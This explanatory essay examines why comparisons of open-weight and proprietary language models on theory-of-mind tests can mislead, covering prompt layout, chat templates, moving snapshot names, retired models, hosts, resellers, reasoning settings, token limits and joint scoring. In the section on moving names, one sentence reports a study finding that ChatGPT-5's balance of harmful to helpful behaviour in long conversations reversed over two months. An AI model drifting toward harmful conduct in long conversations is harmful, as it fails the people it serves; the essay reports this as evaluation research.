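The BigToM prompts differ in ways that anyone would expect to matter, but changes that should make no difference can also affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt, such as capital letters, spaces, line breaks and whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer". They tested ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, none of them designed to measure theory of mind. The median difference between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points across layouts.

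GPT-3.5's scores varied by up to 56 points, so the problem was not confined to open-weight models. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, changing the layout reversed the lead, again by at least 2 points, about 14% of the time. Some of the leads in the theory-of-mind comparisons are about that size. For example, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-405B by 2 points on Hi-ToM, with a single prompt for each model.

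Those models are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy that any variant caused and averaged it over the six tests. Padding the prompt with stray characters, such as quotation marks or line breaks, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than 1 point and Llama-3.3-70B's by almost 7. Rewording the question lowered GPT-5's accuracy by almost 6 points and Llama's by less than 1. Padding would widen the gap between these two models by about 6 points, and rewording would narrow it by about 5.

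On average over all the kinds of change, GPT-5 lost more accuracy than Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least of any model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile than it is in normal use. Among the six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Asking Claude for a chain of thought raised its accuracy but reduced its average drop only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

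Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Many studies search the model's output for an exact string, or compare the probabilities of the option letters instead of reading its written answer, so a correct answer in an unexpected form is marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, this reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to half a point. The correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

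Their case is strong for easy questions but weaker for hard ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking of the four models still depended heavily on the template. When people marked a sample of the answers, 27% of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Better marking removes part of the problem. It might have raised LLaMA's chain-of-thought scores on BigToM if the model reached an answer but put it in the wrong form, but it could not have helped if the model never answered.

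The answer key can change a ranking too. Bawatneh and colleagues re-marked the same lists of beliefs from their models against reference answers from a Mistral model instead of Claude. With Claude's answers as the key, the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro led the open-weight Gemma-3 27B by 3.6 points. With Mistral's, Gemma led by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

The order of the options is easier to deal with. Tong and colleagues asked each CogToM question five times, moving every option through each of the four positions and then shuffling them once more, and averaged the results. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score about 25%, the same as guessing. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites two studies in which the order of options and the way of selecting an answer changed the rankings on public leaderboards, so the extra runs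 are useful. However, they control only for position, and every model still got a single wording of the instructions.

### Prompts that tell the model how to think

Some prompts go beyond layout and suggest a way to solve the problem. One is SimToM, which has the model work out what a character knows before answering the question. *UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with and without SimToM on ten sets of theory-of-mind questions, eight of them from ToMBench.

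SimToM prompting raised GPT-4o's score on seven of the ten sets and lowered Llama 3 8B's on all ten. On stories in which someone reacts in an unexpected way, GPT-4o's lead doubled from 15.3 points to 30.6. On the false-belief stories, both models scored about 10 points lower, so the gap barely changed. Llama beat GPT-4o on stories with several interacting characters, with or without SimToM. GPT-4o mini, another proprietary model, lost points on eight of the ten sets, so the benefit doesn't depend only on whether a model is proprietary or open-weight. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini may have done worse with SimToM because both are small.

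The exact wording of an instruction about mental states may matter less than its content. *PICTURE* (2026) reports that six ways of asking GPT-3.5 what a character does and does not know gave almost the same false-belief score on ToMi, between 82.3% and 83.5%. Misleading or irrelevant instructions lowered the score. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models on questions about what speakers imply, which are close to the hinting and irony tests. Asking for a chain of thought helped most with short items, and an instruction about mental states helped most in long dialogues, but scores with either prompt were more sensitive to wording than scores with a plain question. The best prompt can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

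A false-belief test partly measures whether the respondent thinks to consider what Sally saw. A model prompted to list what each character knows doesn't have to think of this itself. Its score then measures how well it carries out the remaining steps, and isn't comparable with the score of a child who had no such hint.

### Chat templates

Even when a researcher sends every model the same words, the models receive different text, because software adds special markers around each message. Each family of models has its own pattern of markers, called a chat template, which developers also use in the conversations they train the model on.

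The templates can also add content. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, a 2024 paper, reprints three of them. The Qwen2.5 template includes the model's name, its maker and a statement that it is a helpful assistant. The Llama 3.1 template includes the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date. The Qwen3 template places an empty reasoning section before the answer so that the model replies directly.

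Researchers can leave out the chat template when they test an open-weight model. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) gave open-weight models the story, question and options as plain text ending with "Answer:", then compared the probabilities of the possible answers. This treats base and chat models alike, which is also why *LLM DNA* (2025) argues for leaving templates out when a study compares the two. Researchers usually can't do this with a proprietary chat model, because its owner's software adds the template. A study that left out the template for Llama and then queried GPT through its interface would test GPT, but not Llama, in the format used in its training.

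It is hard to predict which model would gain from using a chat template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested, usually by a lot. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), adding it changed the size of the lead Qwen2.5's chat models had over its base models on a measure of agreement with reference rankings, but the chat models always stayed ahead. Neither study used theory-of-mind questions. Researchers comparing models should at least state whether they used the template, because "the same prompt" can mean with or without it.

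### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

A researcher can give every model an identical prompt or look for the prompt that suits each model best. Most comparisons so far have used identical or nearly identical prompts. This takes little work, is easy to repeat, and keeps the researcher from putting more effort into one model's prompt than another's. It also shows how the models perform on that exact prompt, which a company needs to know if it plans to send one fixed prompt to whichever model it buys.

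The premise in the argument about theory of mind concerns how well each model can do in favourable conditions. If Claude 1.3 can infer what a character will do but shows it only after an example, its score of 27% understates its ability, even though GPT-4 got the same prompt. Using the best prompt for each model comes closer to measuring what each can do.

The choice of prompt can matter a lot for open-weight models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared one standard prompt with the best of several for each of six models, on seven tests of general and medical knowledge and reasoning. The open-weight Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 7.0, while the four proprietary models gained between 2.3 and 5.0. Llama's gap to the top model, OpenAI's o3-mini, shrank from 13.7 points to 9.0. Rankings changed on five of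 the seven tests, though the ranking by average score stayed the same. Most of the gain came from asking for a chain of thought, which did little for o3-mini because its developer had already trained it to reason before answering.

Even if ten prompts are equally good, one will score highest by luck, so a researcher who chooses the best prompt by its score on the test questions will overstate the model's ability. Aali and colleagues used software to search for good prompts on separate questions, but their best-prompt figures take each model's highest score on the test questions, so the gains may be slightly overstated. A fair comparison also requires equal effort in finding a prompt for each model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults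 changed its ranking. In a theory-of-mind study, the researcher must also decide which prompts give too much help.

With the best prompt for each model, GPT-4 scores 100% on BigToM's forward-action questions, Claude 1.3 scores 97% and LLaMA scores 49%. If prompts with worked reasoning are excluded because of the BigToM paper's warning about copying, the scores are 98%, 88% and 49%. GPT-4 then leads Claude by 10 points, compared with 52 when both get the same zero-shot prompt. It leads LLaMA by 49 points, but LLaMA's best score is no better than the 50% a model could get by guessing on the false-belief versions, so four prompts may not have been enough to find out what LLaMA could do.

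Sclar and colleagues recommend avoiding the choice by reporting the range of scores over many reasonable prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst, a difference that a single score would not have shown. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends that studies publish the exact template, generation settings, item order, number of prompts and rule for combining the results.

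On BigToM's forward-action questions, GPT-4 scored from 79% to 100% across four prompts, and LLaMA scored from 10% to 49%. These ranges do not overlap, so GPT-4 outscored this copy of LLaMA whichever prompt each received. Claude 1.3 scored from 27% to 97%, which overlapped both other ranges.

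## Which system was tested: versions, hosts and reasoning settings

In the BigToM comparison, the snapshot gpt-4-0314 outscored one quantised copy of LLaMA-65B. Treating this as a result about GPT-4 and LLaMA relies on the argument's second premise, that each name refers to one fixed system. That premise is often false, because the owner of a proprietary model can change which system its name refers to, and an open-weight model can run differently on different companies' servers. Many newer models also have a reasoning mode that can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

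### Names that move

Owners of proprietary models often offer them both as dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, and under undated names, such as gpt-4. An undated name is an alias for whichever snapshot the owner currently chooses. If the owner redirects the alias during a study, the researcher will report answers from two snapshots under one name.

OpenAI's alias chat-latest, for example, points to the model that ChatGPT is using at the time, and the company's *Changelog* lists updates to it in June, August, October and November 2026. The October update came on the 7th, so a researcher who ran half of a test on the 6th and half on the 8th would have mixed two versions. Behaviour can change a great deal under the same name. In a study described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart,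 and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A chatbot's website can also differ from the programming interface. The website usually adds a hidden system message and may give the model tools such as web search, which it could use to look up a published test story. The model may differ too, since OpenAI recommends that most customers of its programming interface use models other than chat-latest. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, whereas Gandhi and colleagues requested a named snapshot, so "GPT-4" may have referred to different systems in the two studies.

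Naming a dated snapshot solves most of this, but the software that runs the model can still change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made two of its GPT-6 models worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

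Something similar may explain why gpt-4-0613 scored so much lower on FANToM in October 2023 than in June. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because over hundreds of question sets about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues might have changed their prompts or scoring, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether OpenAI also changed something.

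### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, both of which also appear in FANToM, on the same tasks. In one task, 1,000 questions asked whether a number is prime, and the correct answer was yes for half of them. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June snapshot of GPT-4 wrote only about four characters on average, the length of "[No]", compared with 638 for the March snapshot.

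Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less able. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour on a particular prompt. The first version of the study had asked only about primes, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither could do the task, and only the direction of the guessing had changed.

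The 84.0% comes from a later version of the study, which included composite numbers. It does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because it is not good evidence that the March snapshot could test for primes. They had left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than four in five composite numbers in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model that checked for those three factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 91%.

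The programming results also support the view that behaviour changed. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as written fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June one. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the June programs did better than the March ones, scoring 70% while the March score stayed at 52%.

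A theory-of-mind test could go wrong in the same way. In one of the study's instruction-following tests, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because the June snapshot capitalised the first letter. If a false-belief test had been scored that strictly, the formatting change would have looked like a collapse in social reasoning.

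The June snapshot did better than the March one on FANToM, so GPT-4 did not consistently improve or get worse across tasks. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The study also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on a survey of opinions, a useful check that few comparisons include. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the answers changed. Repeating the run changed 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one, so most of the 27% came from the change of version rather than from variation between runs.

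### Retired models

Researchers can repeat a study of a proprietary model only while the owner still offers that model. In a much-cited false-belief study from 2023, Trott and colleagues tested one model, text-davinci-002. OpenAI withdrew it on 4 January 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, reused the same 192 passages and the answers of 613 people. They ran 41 open-weight models on their own hardware. The best model got 74.5% of the passages right, roughly what earlier work had found for GPT-3, while people got about 82.7%. The new study tests whether the old finding holds for other models, but nobody can now rerun the original study.

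The same is happening to the other OpenAI models in the theory-of-mind literature. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its November 2026 update.

| Model | Where it appears | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | False-belief study by Trott and colleagues, 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | BigToM, FANToM | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | FANToM, ToMBench | 23 October 2026 |
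| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | Story tests by Du and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (last two snapshots) | Various comparisons since 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | CogToM | 1 April 2027 |

Of the OpenAI models in the earlier table of results, only GPT-5.5 is still available with no announced shutdown date. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, though it announced the last GPT-4o shutdowns three months ahead. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. Anyone who saved the LLaMA-65B files in 2023 can still run them and repeat LLaMA's half of the BigToM comparison, but most researchers cannot repeat GPT-4's half.

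### The same weights on different hosts

Downloaded weights don't change, but many researchers never download them because the largest models need too much hardware. The official guide for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 16 high-end processors as the minimum for one common configuration. Researchers often send their questions to a host instead. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a study of reasoning, tested all 12 of its open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. The paper reports the temperature and random seed, but a different provider could still give different answers with the same settings.

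A host chooses how many bits to use for each parameter and which software runs the model. It also applies the chat template and the sampling settings, and it can get either wrong. Customers may not know about these choices, because they see only the model's name and its output.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a way to check a host using only the text it returns. They sent the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy built from Meta's published weights. Most prompts were the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia passage, which the model had to continue. A model's answers to the same prompt vary at temperature 1, so the researchers collected many continuations from each source and compared the two collections as a whole.

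Their measure of similarity counts the positions at which two continuations have the same character. They then calculated a distance between the collections:

distance = average similarity within the reference collection + average similarity within the host's collection − 2 × average similarity between the two collections

If the host runs the same model in the same way, its texts should resemble the reference texts about as much as the reference texts resemble one another, and the distance will be close to zero. Chance alone can produce some distance, so the test flags a host only if the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Gao and colleagues also flagged a host only if it differed from both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy, since running a model at 16 bits is normal.

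In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each one Llama model at one host, across nine hosts and four models (the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of the four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

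Some of the 20 passes may be mistakes. In trials with deliberate changes such as quantisation, the test detected a typical change 77% of the time, and the version of the test used on the hosts was less sensitive. Some failures were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 was. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any change that could affect the output. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers, and Together mentioned quantisation.

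A failed test means that the text differs from the reference, but not why, or whether the answers are worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sources was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Text from Perplexity was less varied than the reference, which would matter a lot to a study that samples the same question many times and less to one that takes the most common answer.

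### Later checks of hosts

Hosts still differed in 2025 and 2026. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI compared other companies' versions of Kimi K2 with its own and found that some were only 61–72% similar. The comparison measured how the model called software tools, so it is weak evidence about how hosts differ on theory-of-mind stories.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about short tests. It checked seven ways of reaching hosted DeepSeek models and measured their average and most extreme departures from a reference. Neither measure had much relationship with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. On long programming and computer tasks, large extreme departures were associated with a success rate that fell as the tasks gave the model more chances to go wrong.

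Most theory-of-mind questions are closer to GPQA Diamond, with one short answer each, so a slightly different host may not change scores much. This is only a reasonable guess because the study covered only seven routes and no theory-of-mind questions. The host could have a larger effect on a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

The effect of quantisation also depends on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalyses text released by Gao and colleagues, using a classifier trained to tell original from altered models by short runs of characters. The classifier separated quantised copies of Llama 3 70B from a 16-bit copy almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing with Llama 3 8B. Quantisation may still have changed the smaller model's text in ways the classifier missed. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output checks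 unreliable for detecting quantisation. Results for these models therefore can't settle how much quantisation affected LLaMA-65B on BigToM.

Even one host with one set of weights does not always give the same answer at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other customers are using the server. A small difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Many of the 80 presumably reached the same conclusion, but researchers should still repeat each question and report how much the results vary.

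### Resellers of proprietary models

Researchers can also reach a proprietary model through a reseller. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, including China, so resellers offer it there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 that researchers had used in 187 papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one shadow API.

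Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of these services by comparing the style of each endpoint's answers with that of known models, a method they call fingerprinting. Eleven of the endpoints did not match the model they were sold as. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

The fingerprints are probabilistic, so they don't prove that a reseller substituted a cheaper model. Still, a 47-point drop is larger than most of the gaps between open-weight and proprietary models in the theory-of-mind comparisons. If a study used such a reseller, its "Gemini" score might have come from another model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose the exact service they used and verify it where they can.

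### Reasoning as a setting

For some models, researchers also have to choose whether the model reasons before it answers. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. In other cases, researchers choose between two related models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini always reason, but researchers can set the effort to low, medium or high.

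*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems, five with reasoning and four without, on three tests. Hi-ToM, the story test with 15 possible containers, includes questions about beliefs up to the fourth order. ToMATO consists of conversations between language models playing characters, with questions about first- and second-order mental states. ToMBench's questions are mostly first-order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

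| Model | Access | Reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | No | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | Yes | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Proprietary | Yes | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | No | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | Yes | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-weight | No | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
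| Qwen3-8B | Open-weight | Yes | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | No | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | Yes | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

The choice of reasoning setting can reverse a comparison between open-weight and proprietary models. On Hi-ToM, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.7 points higher than the proprietary GPT-4o when neither used reasoning. Between the reasoning models, the proprietary o3 scored 19.8 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

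Reasoning raised overall ToMBench scores in every model family tested, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. The gain was largest on questions about belief, where Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. On questions about desires, however, Qwen3-32B fell from 68.9% without reasoning to 65.0% with it.

On ToMATO, reasoning lowered the score in every model family, though o3 scored only half a point below GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, 5.7 points. Its accuracy hardly changed on first-order beliefs but fell from 59.5% to 49.3% on second-order beliefs.

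On Hi-ToM, o3 and Qwen3-32B did better than their counterparts without reasoning, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did worse. DeepSeek-R1 got 98.8% of the plain factual questions right but only 19.6% of the deeply nested fourth-order ones, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

Only the Qwen3 pairs isolate the effect of reasoning, since GPT-4o and o3 also differ in other training. Qwen3-32B solved partly different questions with and without reasoning. Of the 240 fourth-order questions on Hi-ToM, it solved 58 in both settings, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Its total scores, 44.6% with reasoning and 40.4% without, differ by only 10 questions, although the results differed on 88.

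### Why reasoning might hurt

The first of Gong and colleagues' two explanations is that the models reason for too long and abandon correct answers. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were concentrated among its longest responses, around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its score from 83.8% to 69.3%. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, higher than with full reasoning or none.

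The other explanation is that the answer options distract the models. A model may try to justify each option in turn instead of working through the story. Without the options, DeepSeek-R1's score on Hi-ToM rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning, but fell by about 5 points without reasoning.

However, Gong and colleagues also limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer, and the question counts as wrong. An English token averages a little over four characters, so 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters, about the response length where DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated. Its longest responses may have been counted as wrong only because the limit cut them off.

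In their story tests, Du and colleagues also used Hi-ToM but allowed four times as many tokens, and the results suggest that the limit mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored similarly in the two studies, with 56.3% in theirs and 58.6% in Gong and colleagues'. With reasoning, it scored 88.0% under the higher limit and 68.0% under the lower one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.3% under the higher limit and 54.9% under the lower one, and its responses under the higher limit averaged almost four times the length that Gong and colleagues allowed. GPT-4o also scored 9 points higher in Du and colleagues' study, so the studies differed in other ways too, and the limit may not account for the whole difference.

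Running out of tokens before answering could also account for much of the evidence about overthinking. Stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens shortens its reasoning but also guarantees an answer, and either could have raised the score. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards the output limit, so if the 2,048-token limit applied to o3, a higher effort setting would have made it run out more often. Removing 15 options gives a model less to write about, which would help it finish in time. But Gong and colleagues show a transcript of a model searching through the options in a confused way, so distraction is probably part of the explanation.

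The limit on response length is less likely to explain the ToMATO results, because DeepSeek-R1's errors there were less concentrated among very long responses. Those results are the better evidence that reasoning can hurt performance on a theory-of-mind test, though the effect is small. The large losses on Hi-ToM should not be treated as evidence of this until someone counts the responses that ended without an answer and reruns them with a higher limit.

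Some reasoning helped on Hi-ToM in an experiment where ordinary chain-of-thought prompts raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with its reasoning mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. The scores without these prompts were lower than in the paper's main results, where the same two models got 69.4% and 58.6%. These gaps of 3 to 6 points between runs in one paper are as large as many reported differences between models.

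### Matching open-weight and proprietary models

A fair comparison would give open-weight and proprietary models the same chance to reason, but researchers have much less control over the proprietary ones. With Qwen3 they can read the reasoning, count its tokens, stop it at any point and force an answer. OpenAI doesn't disclose o3's actual reasoning, so Gong and colleagues had to leave o3 and o4-mini out of their analysis of response lengths. When o3 gives a wrong answer, outsiders can't see whether it lost track of a character or misread the options.

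Effort settings don't solve the problem, because "high" doesn't stand for a fixed number of tokens and the owner may change what it does in the next version. Researchers also can't always turn reasoning off. OpenAI offers no such setting for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so researchers can compare it with Qwen3-32B when both reason, but not when neither does. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't allow a custom temperature or return word probabilities, so researchers can't run it at temperature 0 or read the probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn" directly.

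An equal token limit also treats models unequally. A limit of 2,048 tokens hardly affects GPT-4o, which answers directly, but can cut off most of DeepSeek-R1's output. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit can allow one model more words than another. If the limit covers both reasoning and answer, a model loses points for writing at length, much as LLaMA seems to have lost points on BigToM for failing to follow the format.

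Researchers can test each model at several token limits or effort settings and plot its score against the tokens it used, which the owners of proprietary models generally report for billing even when they hide the reasoning. If one model scores higher at every level of token use, the ranking doesn't depend on the setting. If the curves cross, one model does better with little reasoning and the other with more. Researchers should also report the share of questions left unanswered for each curve, so that readers can tell wrong answers from responses cut off by the token limit.

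### What a report needs to state

Wu and colleagues define the thing under test as a "served model instance", made up of a model family, a version, a numerical precision, the settings that control its output and the interface around it. A theory-of-mind study needs a few more details for someone else to repeat it:

- the full name of the snapshot, or for an open-weight model the exact file and the number of bits per parameter
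- the dates of the runs, including any later reruns
- where the model ran: the owner's website, the owner's programming interface, a named host or reseller, or the researchers' own machines, with the software and its version
- the system message and the chat template, or a statement that there was none
- the temperature, any other sampling settings and the random seed, and which of these the service did not let the researchers choose
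- whether reasoning was on, at what effort, and the maximum number of tokens, including whether that maximum covered the reasoning
- how many responses hit the limit or gave no usable answer, and how the researchers scored them
- how many times each question ran, and how much the answers varied between runs of the same version
- every prompt and every raw answer, which for a retired model such as gpt-4-0314 are all that most other researchers can still check

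## How answers are scored, and when a habit of answering looks like understanding

A study can name its snapshot, host and settings and still report a misleading score. The argument's third premise is that a score reflects the ability, not a habit of answering or a flaw in the marking. In tests by Strachan and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 70B was the weakest model overall but beat people at recognising faux pas, probably because it tends to answer that speakers don't know things. Even without such a habit, a scoring rule can mislead by turning a modest difference between two models into a huge one, as in Kosinski's false-belief study.

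### Kosinski's 40 tasks

Kosinski gave 11 models 20 tasks with misleading containers, like the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", and 20 in which someone moves an object. In one of these, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while he is away. In the final version of the study, published in November 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, each solved 20%. The open-weight models were GPT-1, GPT-2 and BLOOM, all base models from 2022 or earlier, so the study is a poor test of open-weight models in general.

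Each task has eight stories to guard against mistaking a habit of answering for understanding. The reversed stories show whether a model simply favors one word, and the three true-belief controls show whether it always treats characters as mistaken. In one control Sam looks inside the bag, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 one story of each kind, one sentence at a time, and recorded how its predictions changed. Before the cat story gave the cat's location, GPT-4 completed "John will look for the cat in the" with "box" 61% of the time and "basket" 31%. Once John had put the cat in the basket, "basket" rose to about 100% and stayed there after Mark moved the cat, although GPT-4 correctly predicted that the cat itself was now in the box. A fixed preference for one word could not produce that pattern.

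Software accepted any completion that began with the expected word, and people reviewed the rest. They rejected vague answers, such as that a detective believes a container holds "valuable evidence" when the story called for bullets or pills. Kosinski thinks follow-up questions would have raised the models' scores somewhat. A model must answer all 16 questions correctly to pass a task, so it fails if even one completion is too vague.

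The strict scoring also makes it harder to interpret the study's best-known comparison, which puts GPT-4 level with six-year-old children. The children's figures come from ordinary false-belief tests, which don't require a child to get 16 related questions right. Six-year-olds would probably score lower under Kosinski's rule, so the comparison may understate GPT-4's performance relative to theirs.

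### How a joint score widens a gap

Suppose one model gets each story right 95% of the time and another gets each right 80% of the time. If errors on different stories are independent, the chance of getting all eight right is:

- 0.95⁸ = 0.66 for the first model
- 0.80⁸ = 0.17 for the second

Scoring by task has turned a gap of 15 points per story into one of about 50 points per task. In the published results, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, which, by the same calculation in reverse, corresponds to getting about 96% and 82% of the stories right. GPT-4's 55-point lead could therefore come from a difference of about 15 points per story. Both numbers are legitimate, but readers who treat the 55 points as the difference in ability will overestimate it.

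Errors are rarely independent, though. If a confusing setting makes a model fail every version of the same task, its errors cluster in a few tasks and its joint score falls less. A model that gets 80% of stories right could then solve as many as 80% of the tasks. But a model that fails the same control in every task gets seven stories out of eight right, or 87.5%, and solves no tasks. The joint score alone can't distinguish that model from one that fails every story, which is a good reason to publish the score for each version as well.

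The arithmetic also changes how to read the study's revisions. In an early version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks. With the final stories and scoring rule, it solved 5%. Text-davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' criticisms, and then to 20% when he added the true-belief controls.

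The second drop is not evidence that text-davinci-003 answered as if characters are always wrong, though it may have done so. Adding the controls raised the number of stories in a task from two, the false-belief story and its reversal, to eight. A model that gets through two stories 60% of the time would get through four such pairs only 0.60⁴ = 13% of the time, even if the controls were exactly as hard as the original stories. The model's actual score was 20%, a little better than that.

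GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% across the same revisions, which Kosinski takes as a sign that its predictions were robust. Increasing the number of stories from two to eight would by itself lower 95% to about 81%. The two scores also come from different versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023.

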